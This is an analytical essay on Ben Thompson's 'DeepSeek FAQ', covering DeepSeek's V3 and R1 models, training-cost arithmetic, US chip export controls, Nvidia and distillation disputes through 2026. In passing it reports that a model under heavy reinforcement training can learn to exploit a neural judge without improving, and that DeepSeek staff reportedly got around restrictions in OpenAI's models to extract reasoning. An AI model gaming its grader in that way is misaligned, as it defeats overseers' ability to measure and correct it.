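# Ben Thompson's "DeepSeek FAQ" on export controls and the US–China AI race

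## What did the "DeepSeek FAQ" argue, and what prompted it?

Ben Thompson, an American analyst of the technology business, published "DeepSeek FAQ" on his site Stratechery on 27 January 2025. The FAQ explained how DeepSeek, a young Chinese AI lab, had built language models nearly as good as the best American ones for what looked like very little money. The United States was trying to slow China down by refusing to sell it advanced chips. Thompson argued that the US would do better to out-invent China and regulate its own AI companies less.

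Thompson started Stratechery in 2013 and previously worked at Microsoft and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, according to his *About* page. He lived in Taiwan for many years and moved back to the United States in 2025. His readers include executives and investors in the industries he covers, according to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*. They pay for his daily updates, but his longer weekly articles, including the FAQ, are free.

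### The week before

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to work through a problem in many steps before answering. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That day investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs use for training, lost more than $600 billion in market value.

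Thompson had already covered R1 in an update on Tuesday 21 January. His main conclusions were that a model could learn step-by-step reasoning from reinforcement learning alone (training by reward, with no examples to copy) and that distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) was powerful. Six days later he stood by both points, but opened the FAQ by admitting that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider debate about the United States and China.

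Thompson had been through something similar in September 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Many people in Washington had thought China could not make such a chip, because SMIC could not buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. But SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip a year earlier, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had once shipped such chips in volume using only the older, deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC could do the same with equipment it already owned, particularly if it was willing to discard a lot of faulty chips. The chip therefore did not surprise Thompson, but he had not foreseen the "overwrought reaction" in Washington. In his telling, officials who did not understand chipmaking felt blindsided, and a dramatic expansion of the export rules followed. He sensed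 a similar reaction over the DeepSeek weekend. He thought the details of what DeepSeek had done mattered less than what people's reactions revealed about their assumptions.

The question-and-answer form suits that diagnosis. Thompson invented a reader who has clearly spent the weekend online and who puts about thirty questions and interjections to him. This reader finds the training cost "impossibly low", has heard that DeepSeek owns 50,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and worries about the Nvidia stock they own. Thompson first reviews DeepSeek's older models. He mentions export controls early and often, but doesn't discuss whether they are good policy until well past the halfway point.

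### V2, V3 and R1

Much of what alarmed people about R1 came from its predecessors. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024. It matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many of the tests DeepSeek ran for its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Two ideas from the earlier V2 made V3 economical.

One is DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words, and an ordinary model runs every token through all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture of experts, much of the network is divided into small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek made its experts smaller than others had and added a few shared ones that process every token.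 If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the rest sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, which the system lowers for overused experts and raises for underused ones after every training step.

The other idea, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is answering. A model keeps two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every token so far, so that it can refer back to them. This store becomes very large over a long conversation. DeepSeek's method keeps a compressed version of the store and reconstructs the keys and values from it. V2's store was 93.3% smaller than that of DeepSeek's previous large model, and V2 cost 42.5% less to train, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek-V2 is a Chinese flagship open source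 Mixture-of-Experts model*.

Thompson dated V2 to "last January", but DeepSeek released it on 7 May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*. He may have been thinking of the paper that introduced DeepSeek's mixture of experts, which came out in January 2024. The error does not affect his point that the main ideas had been public for months before anyone panicked.

R1 began as an experiment called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company's researchers gave V3's base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no worked solutions to imitate. They used a set of rules to reward the model separately for a correct answer and for putting its working between a pair of markers, but they didn't grade the working itself. They also decided against using a second neural network as a judge, because they had found that a model under heavy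 training can learn to exploit such a judge without getting better at the task.

For each problem, the training system sampled a group of answers and compared every answer with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of sixteen answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If fifteen of the sixteen are right, each right answer gets only about +0.26, so training reinforces right answers more strongly on questions the model usually gets wrong.

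On AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. An early version of o1, the OpenAI model that popularized reasoning models, scored 74.4% and 83.3% on the same two measures. R1-Zero's answers lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to revisit its earlier steps. In one transcript, an intermediate version stops partway through some algebra and outputs the words "an aha moment".

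R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate new training data, retrained the base model on that data and on more general material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above the December 2024 version of o1.

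DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run the trained model. It did not publish the training data, so Thompson thought "open source" was the wrong phrase. He considered R1-Zero more important than R1 and thought it confirmed the "bitter lesson", an old observation in AI research that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

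### Chip controls before 27 January 2025

The chip controls were a little over two years old when Thompson wrote. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first round on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips, so they covered manufacturing equipment too.

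One test for whether a chip was restricted was how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that communicated more slowly. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes one of these, the H800, as a degraded version of the H100. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the communication test and judging chips by their computing performance, which halted sales of the H800 to China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development*. Chinese labs could lawfully buy H800s until that autumn.

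Then, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world but exempted close allies. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one aim was to concentrate the training of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted. Thompson was uneasy about where the controls were going even before R1 came out. In mid-January, he wrote in Stratechery's *Daily Update* that the framework's motivation made sense but its precedent and second-order effects were "worrisome". In the FAQ, he treated this shift to permission-based chip sales as the end point of the panic over Huawei's phone.

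### The argument

Readers have to piece together Thompson's argument from answers scattered among advice about Nvidia stock and jokes about OpenAI's product names, but the answers build on one another.

Thompson began with the cost of V3's final training run, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million. He found the figure plausible but stressed that it excluded earlier research and experiments, so nobody could replicate "DeepSeek the company" for that sum. He also thought DeepSeek had probably used legal chips. Much of V3's design works around the H800's slow communication, and he argued that a lab with H100s would never have gone to that trouble. He acknowledged in passing that the chip controls had "big loopholes".

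Thompson next discussed distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a leading model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The leading model's owner can stop this only by cutting off access. Thompson said he did not know whether DeepSeek had distilled American models, but he thought "it would be odd if they didn't". If the practice is as common as he assumed, a few companies pay the whole cost of advancing the technology and everyone else benefits for free. He thought this probably explained Microsoft's growing distance from OpenAI, since a $100 billion data centre is hard to justify if others will match the models trained there before the building has depreciated.

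He concluded from this that models were becoming commodities. He took R1 as proof that OpenAI had no "special sauce" that others could not replicate, and open weights meant that customers could run a reasoning model without paying OpenAI. When products are interchangeable, the producer with the lowest costs has the advantage, and he noted that China had come to dominate other industries this way. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who made a similar argument that a lead based on secrecy is temporary and that the company's real protection is its team and what they know.

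Thompson expected consumers and the big technology companies to gain most, since cheap models would help anyone who already had products and customers. He listed Meta first among the corporate winners. He called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend" because its assistant, Claude, had made so little impression on the public. Claude had not reached the top 200 in the App Store, according to *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Thompson thought OpenAI might be all right because ChatGPT had made it a consumer company almost by accident.

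When the FAQ's imagined reader asks what the news means for the "chip ban", Thompson first gives the case for it. He argues that a government can stop physical shipments of chips, whereas nobody can embargo software and know-how, and he thinks the United States is "justified" in withholding chips from China. On this view, America's shrinking lead in software makes the controls more important. He also agrees that DeepSeek would do even better with more computing power, so denying it chips might help in the short term.

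The mindset behind the export controls bothered Thompson. The United States, he wrote, had stopped competing through future innovation and was "competing through the denial of innovation in the past". He believed that earlier rounds of controls had led directly to DeepSeek's efficiency gains, and that those gains would carry over to Huawei's Ascend chips. In the long run, he argued, the policy would create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, where America was still dominant.

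Thompson extended the complaint to AI regulation at home. He said OpenAI's "greatest crime" was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he blamed on AI companies that had spread alarm in Washington and stood to gain from rules that would hold back their competitors. He traced the habit of spreading alarm to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse. Six years later, anyone could download a far better model, and Thompson asked how much innovation the country had given up in the meantime.

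This left America with a choice. It could expand the chip controls and put chips and equipment under a permission-based regime, and he acknowledged that there were "very logical reasons" to do so. Or it could accept that it had a real competitor, stop campaigning for regulation and compete. If it competed and won, he wrote, "we will have a Chinese company to thank".

Thompson also observed in the FAQ that AI models were now teaching other models, through distillation, and teaching themselves, through reinforcement learning. "We are watching the assembly of an AI takeoff scenario in realtime", he wrote. In a takeoff, AI improves AI, causing runaway progress. On whether human-level AI was close, he wrote that it "definitely seems like it". He said the prospect of a takeoff explained why SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, would fund OpenAI when Microsoft would not, because there might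 be real returns to being first. He understood people's fears, but said that the development of AI could not be stopped and that the best protection was to have many AIs with no single board in charge. He did not say what a takeoff would mean for the chip controls, although the value of a short-term lead presumably depends on how close a takeoff is.

### First readers

People recommended the FAQ immediately, mostly as an explanation rather than a policy argument. Gruber (2025), a technology blogger who hosts a podcast with Thompson, called it "extraordinarily helpful" the same day and told anyone bewildered by the news to read it first. He highlighted the passages on o1 and on takeoff. Thompson's colleague Andrew Sharp that week called it a "perfect primer" for friends who knew nothing about AI, and suggested sending it to relatives who kept texting with questions.

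Both men work with Thompson, but readers with no such tie reacted similarly. Anders Thoresson, in a post also titled *DeepSeek FAQ* (2025), thought it the best rundown he had read. He quoted a passage about how DeepSeek's engineers had worked around the H800's limits, and Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog on language models, quoted a neighbouring one the next day. The security engineer Alec Muffett, in a post also titled *DeepSeek FAQ*, discussed the politics most. He largely agreed with the article, and especially liked the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded because of the export controls and not in spite of them. He expected "national security" types to disagree.

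Thompson followed up on Tuesday 28 January with an update for subscribers. He listed its themes as the lack of focus in American technology companies, the problem with comparative advantage and the possibility of AI with zero marginal cost. He also discussed several commentators' comparison with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. According to Sharp's summary, he accepted that the shock was healthy for a complacent American industry, but saw an obvious difference, since the Soviet Union had not gone on to explain in detail how to build the rocket.

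## How cheap was DeepSeek-V3, on which chips, and what did that mean for Nvidia?

DeepSeek reported V3's training compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000 and the final tuning 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

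The rental price is the least certain part of this estimate. In *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, The Next Platform said it had no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China. Even at twice that rate, the run would have cost only about $11 million.

### Checking the sum

Many people simply didn't believe the number. In his Stratechery article, Thompson replied that the burden of proof was on the doubters, and that the number looked plausible "once you do all of the math". He gave the ingredients but left the calculation to his readers. V3, he wrote, needs 333.3 billion arithmetic operations per token, and 2,048 H800s can perform at most 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That maximum assumes 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that DeepSeek used for much of the work because the chips handle it faster. So:

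333.3 billion operations × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

4.9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.97 × 10¹⁸ per second ≈ 1.24 million seconds, or 345 hours

345 hours × 2,048 chips ≈ 0.71 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, so its chips would have needed to average only about 27% of their top speed. The claim would have been false if it had required a speed near 100%, because chips lose a lot of time waiting for data.

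Thompson's figure of 333.3 billion operations per token looks too high. It amounts to nine operations for each of the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses per token. Researchers usually count six (two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters), which gives 222 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives 250 billion, presumably because that count includes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones.

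| Count | Operations per token | Total operations | GPU-hours at top speed | Share of top speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FAQ | 333.3 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.71 million | 27% |
| Six per active parameter | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.47 million | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.53 million | 20% |

Thompson's error therefore made the result DeepSeek claimed look slightly harder to achieve than it was. Zhao and colleagues also found that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which agrees with the original report. They reported that the chips ran at 39% to 44% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, which is about 20% to 22% of the 8-bit speed that Thompson used.

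Epoch AI, a research group, did a similar check in January 2025 and got 23%, assuming a slower version of the H800. It found the accusation that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs implausible, and was more puzzled by why the run had been so expensive. It attributed the expense to communication between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts in most of its layers, and those experts usually sit on different chips. Delivering the tokens to their experts over the network between servers would alone take more than eleven days. Sending the results back, and repeating the process for the backward calculation, could take longer than the whole 55-day run, so DeepSeek had to find ways to hide or avoid much of this traffic.

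V3 was still much cheaper to train than its nearest open rival. Willison pointed out when V3 was released that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on a similar amount of text. V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the difference. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues put this at 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times V3's figure.

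None of this proves that DeepSeek told the truth. Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $6 million figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but noted that outsiders can verify only the model's size, not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Still, the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of this kind, and nothing in the arithmetic suggests that DeepSeek hid a larger training run.

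### What the figure leaves out

The $5.576 million excludes salaries and DeepSeek's earlier research, some of it substantial. Before using 8-bit training on V3, Zhao and colleagues tested it on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. A team spent several months developing V2's memory-saving attention method, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

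Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, shared about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips. These included about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, and some H20s, a later model for China. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate.

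The $1.6 billion and $5.576 million figures could both be right, though TechSpot reported the larger one as DeepSeek's "true costs", as if it replaced the smaller. The $5.576 million is a notional rent on about 4% of the Hopper chips for two months. The $1.6 billion is for servers that last for years and that the two companies also use for research, customers' requests and financial trading.

The first version of the R1 paper did not give a training cost. In January, Epoch AI estimated that training R1 on top of V3 had cost about $1 million. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, using 512 H800s, as CTV News reported. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported that the run took 80 hours, which would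 cost only $82,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of the rest went on R1-Zero, the earlier experiment, which ran for 198 hours according to a blog post, *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* At the same rate, the two runs together cost about $285,000.

This figure also covers only the final runs, and it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* stressed. Turning V3 into a reasoning model therefore added only about 5% to the cost. Most of the money went into building a good base model, which helps explain why Thompson spent so much of the FAQ on V3.

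### Was V3 unusually cheap for its time?

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was to be expected. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months before his essay, so the popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions spent by American companies was wrong. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold every year. He also judged that, even without that decline, a model as good as V3 would have needed only about half as much computing as the leading American models. By these estimates, a Chinese or American lab at the end of 2024 should have been able to train something like V3 for about an eighth of what the American models had cost.

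If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, the trend would predict a cost of $3.75 million for V3, an eighth as much. V3's $5.6 million would be a little above that. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best", and that what was new was that a Chinese company had got there first.

His inputs are rough, and he had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for tighter chip controls. The fourfold rate is a guess. In 2020 his former team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, although that left out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently labs use it. The factor of two is his judgement of a rival's model. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, as it appeared to be on many of DeepSeek's published tests, the trend alone would predict a cost of $7.5 million in the same example, and DeepSeek did slightly better.

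I would not rely on the figure of eight, but either way V3 was somewhere near the trend and nowhere near a hundred times cheaper. Patel and colleagues also used a fourfold annual rate, and told readers not to be shocked if costs fell by another factor of five by the end of 2025. They still credited DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and quality first.

### The H800 and the export rules

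The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 in the number formats that matter for AI, but its links to other chips are slower. NVLink, which connects the eight chips inside a server, carries 400 gigabytes a second on the H800, compared with 900 on the H100, according to Zhao and colleagues. The FAQ sometimes calls this link speed "memory bandwidth", a term that normally refers to how fast a chip reads its own memory.

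DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 and its training around this. They avoided splitting layers across chips, because the chips would have had to exchange partial results constantly. They also scheduled the work so a chip could process one batch of tokens while data for another was in transit.

DeepSeek also restricted the router. In each of these layers, V3 has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and the router sends each token to eight experts. In the worst case, the system would have to send a token to all eight servers over a network about four times slower than NVLink. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. The system sends one copy to each of those servers, then uses NVLink to pass it to the right chips inside.

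DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to managing this traffic. Its engineers wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Thompson called this an "insane level of optimization" and took it as his main evidence that DeepSeek had no H100s to train on.

He was partly right. Zhao and colleagues confirm that they avoided splitting layers because NVLink was slow. They also write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, though their network design could in theory connect 16,384. But the four-server limit addresses the slower network between servers, and a cluster of H100s with the same network cards would have the same bottleneck. Some of these techniques would have been worth using on better chips too. The design of one training run also doesn't show what else DeepSeek owned.

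Thompson wrote that DeepSeek had not violated the chip ban because it covered H100s but not H800s. The rules changed in October 2023 to cover H800s too. DeepSeek trained V3 a year later, so whether it complied depends on when it acquired the chips. Amodei thought they had probably shipped before the change, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant".

Whether DeepSeek had H100s is harder to settle. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of them. Thompson guessed that Wang had misread a post about 50,000 Hopper chips of all kinds, and Patel and colleagues, whose lead author wrote that post, confirmed that 50,000 Hoppers did not mean 50,000 H100s. Their own SemiAnalysis estimate still included about 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China. Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek had any,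 someone must have smuggled them. However, the estimate covers chips that DeepSeek had "access to", which might include some rented abroad, and the rules at the time restricted shipments to China more than remote use. Thompson's "Nope" is reasonable for the V3 run, but he could not have known whether it held for all of DeepSeek's chips.

### Nvidia after the crash

Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value on 27 January 2025, a record loss for a single day. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips, according to TIME. Luca Paolini, chief strategist at Pictet Asset Management, told the magazine that R1 might reduce capital investment in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's shares recovered to close higher, and this fits Thompson's view that companies buying computing power would gain from cheaper AI.

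Thompson thought Nvidia had two "moats", or advantages that keep competitors out. One was CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips, which works only on Nvidia chips. The other was Nvidia's ability to connect many chips to work as one. American labs had found it easiest to keep buying better Nvidia systems, but DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering on weaker systems was an alternative.

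DeepSeek's work is weak evidence against either moat. PTX is Nvidia's own language, so using it made DeepSeek's engineers more dependent on Nvidia hardware. Zhao and colleagues also made a good case for faster connections between chips. They calculated that the network in a cluster like theirs limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at eighteen times the speed. Both figures are theoretical maximums, but they suggest that DeepSeek's design would benefit more than most from the expensive equipment it couldn't buy.

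Nvidia's moats also faced threats that had little to do with DeepSeek. On the day of the crash, Willison (2025) summarized a case against Nvidia based on programming tools that work across different chips, very large chips that need fewer connections, and Nvidia's biggest customers designing their own chips. More recently, The Next Web reported that the founder of a startup called Infinity told Business Insider it had used AI coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for another chip company in about ten hours. But customers have also built millions of lines of their own code on CUDA, and that code takes longer to replace.

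Thompson gave three reasons for optimism despite these dangers. DeepSeek's methods would presumably work even better with more and faster chips. Reasoning models use more computing power to produce each answer. And cheaper AI should lead people to use more of it. This last argument is known as the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Thompson quoted a social media post from the night before in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument. Thompson thought the post was aimed at the stock market.

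The paradox does not always hold. If each answer needs a tenth as many chips, demand for chips halves when people ask for five times as many answers and triples when they ask for thirty times as many. Neither Thompson nor Nadella estimated how many more answers people would ask for. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the panic, and wrote four days after the crash that DeepSeek's models had already raised prices for H100s and H200s. That evidence is early and comes from a week when unusually many people wanted to try R1.

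R1's low price also made it look more efficient than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margin. A price cut that comes from a lower profit margin is good for Nvidia, because each answer needs as many chips as before and any extra use adds to demand.

Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" for a different reason. He argued that when training gets cheaper, labs spend as much as before, or more, to train better models, because more capable models are so valuable. This could keep demand for chips growing even if customers barely responded to lower prices.

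Nvidia's sales kept growing. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended the day before the crash. In the quarter to October 2025 it was $57.0 billion, 62% more than a year earlier, and Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion that month. Thompson had written that DeepSeek cast "significant doubt" on the most optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, at least in the near term, and that its stock faced uncertainty that investors hadn't yet priced in. He was right that Nvidia would last, but anyone who sold its shares because of his warning would have missed a very large gain.

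It is much harder to say how much of this growth came from cheaper AI. Fortune reported on the day of the crash that big technology companies had already committed $65 billion or more each to capital spending for 2025, so a good part of the demand predated the panic. Labs were also training larger models and moving to reasoning, both of which would have required more chips even if AI prices had not fallen. By 2026 supply was a limit too. The think tank IFP argued that making H200s for China would take capacity from American customers, because the leading AI chips compete for scarce manufacturing inputs such as high-bandwidth memory. A shortage about a year after R1 is strong evidence against the glut that investors feared in January 2025, but either lower prices or a race to build better models could have caused it.

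## Did DeepSeek learn from American models, and did models become a commodity?

In the FAQ, Thompson presented his claim about distillation as a guess. He thought DeepSeek had probably used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write high-quality training text for V3. He also suspected R1 had learned from o1-Pro, a more powerful version of o1, because of some gaps in its abilities. He had no proof, but he believed most labs did this and wrote that "it would be odd if they didn't".

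That week, 404 Media reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had gone further and said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The article was unsympathetic to OpenAI, which had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking.

### V3 and R1

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around restrictions in its models to extract their reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also said R1's reasoning had structures and turns of phrase like those of its own models. After meeting American companies, the committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled American models. The passage it published from OpenAI's letter includes no estimate of how much data DeepSeek took.

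In the version of *DeepSeek-R1* revised for Nature, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not included such text on purpose.

V3 probably learned something from American models, by DeepSeek's own admission. We can't tell from the similar phrasing whether this was deliberate, because a model trained on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers would also pick up its phrasing. OpenAI's claim about grading and filtering is more serious, since nobody does that by accident. DeepSeek's statement doesn't address that claim, because it covers the base model's training text but not the examples DeepSeek later used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1.

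DeepSeek said that R1-Zero wrote the few thousand worked examples used at the start of R1's training. DeepSeek's researchers collected several R1-Zero solutions to each problem, kept the correct and readable ones, and had V3 and human annotators tidy them up. The source of these examples matters because they had a large effect on reasoning. Fine-tuning on them raised the AIME 2024 score of V3's base model from 15.6% to 59.0%, before the model had any reinforcement learning of its own.

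A few thousand solutions from o1 might have done as much, and outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word that it didn't use any. But R1-Zero was given no worked examples, and the revised paper reports a final score of 77.9% for it. If that is right, DeepSeek already had a good teacher model of its own. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1", but the public evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

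Distillation also can't explain why V3's final training run was cheap, because processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes the same amount of computing no matter who wrote them. Copied answers could have improved V3 at the same cost and saved DeepSeek some of the research that its $5.576 million figure leaves out. Just Security wrote a year after R1 that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone", but it relied on disclosures from February 2026, which mostly concern later models.

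### The campaigns of 2026

That month, OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models, now to train R1's successor. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail than the reports from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted help with coding and with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using other software. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. When Anthropic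 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's exchanges would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of what V3 read in training. They could still have been useful, given how much a few thousand examples helped R1. But Anthropic counted requests without measuring how much they improved any model, and it did not link DeepSeek's traffic to V3 or R1.

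Anthropic claimed that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it competes with those labs and supports chip controls, so it has reasons to think so. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and used to sit on OpenAI's board, was more cautious in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought it unlikely that this was the only or even the main reason they keep up. She explained that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. Her view fits the evidence better than either Mahmood's or the idea that DeepSeek owed everything to clever engineering.

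Anthropic responded to distillation by building systems to detect it, and it began sharing warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. It also tightened identity checks on some types of account and was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and others of industrial-scale distillation in a memo covered by ASIS International. He warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

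Toner pointed out that distillation looks much like ordinary heavy use, so stricter filters will also block legitimate customers. She added that companies focused on stopping distillation may neglect worse threats, such as theft of a model's weights.

### Did the margins go away?

Thompson's economic argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A lab pays for training once, however many customers it has, but every answer costs something to produce. If competitors can copy a leading model cheaply, they can sell something similar for little more than the cost of running it. The leader then has to cut its own price and has little left to pay for training. Thompson wrote in the FAQ that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "capturing a lot of margin" on inference, or running their models, and that this was "going away". He thought the most exposed businesses were those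 that, like Anthropic, sold access to models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them.

The margins were still there eighteen months later, by Thompson's own account. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that came close to the best American ones, and another panic followed. Thompson responded with another Stratechery article, *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, which described Anthropic as having "great margins". Customers wanted more of the best models than the available chips could supply. Meta and SpaceXAI were selling computing capacity to Anthropic because there was much less demand for their own models. Anthropic could afford their markup because it charged its customers a higher one.

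Anthropic, the "biggest loser of the weekend", became one of the industry's strongest companies. Thompson had judged it largely by Claude's obscurity in the App Store, but its opportunity turned out to be in software development. By February 2026 Fortune (2026) was calling Claude a "market-reshaping" coding tool. Thompson credited agents with much of the change, and wrote that even eight months earlier it had not been clear that demand for inference would grow so fast. That is a fair excuse for not predicting in January 2025 how successful Anthropic would be, but a weaker one for singling it out as the main casualty.

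Prices did converge, but not in the way the FAQ implied. In January 2025, a million output tokens cost $60 from o1 and $2.20 from R1, a ratio of 27 to 1. In July 2026, OpenAI charged $30 for its Sol model, half the price of o1, while Moonshot charged $15 for K3, the leading Chinese model, nearly seven times the price of R1. This doesn't look much like a price war, though the comparison is rough because the 2026 models are different and far more capable.

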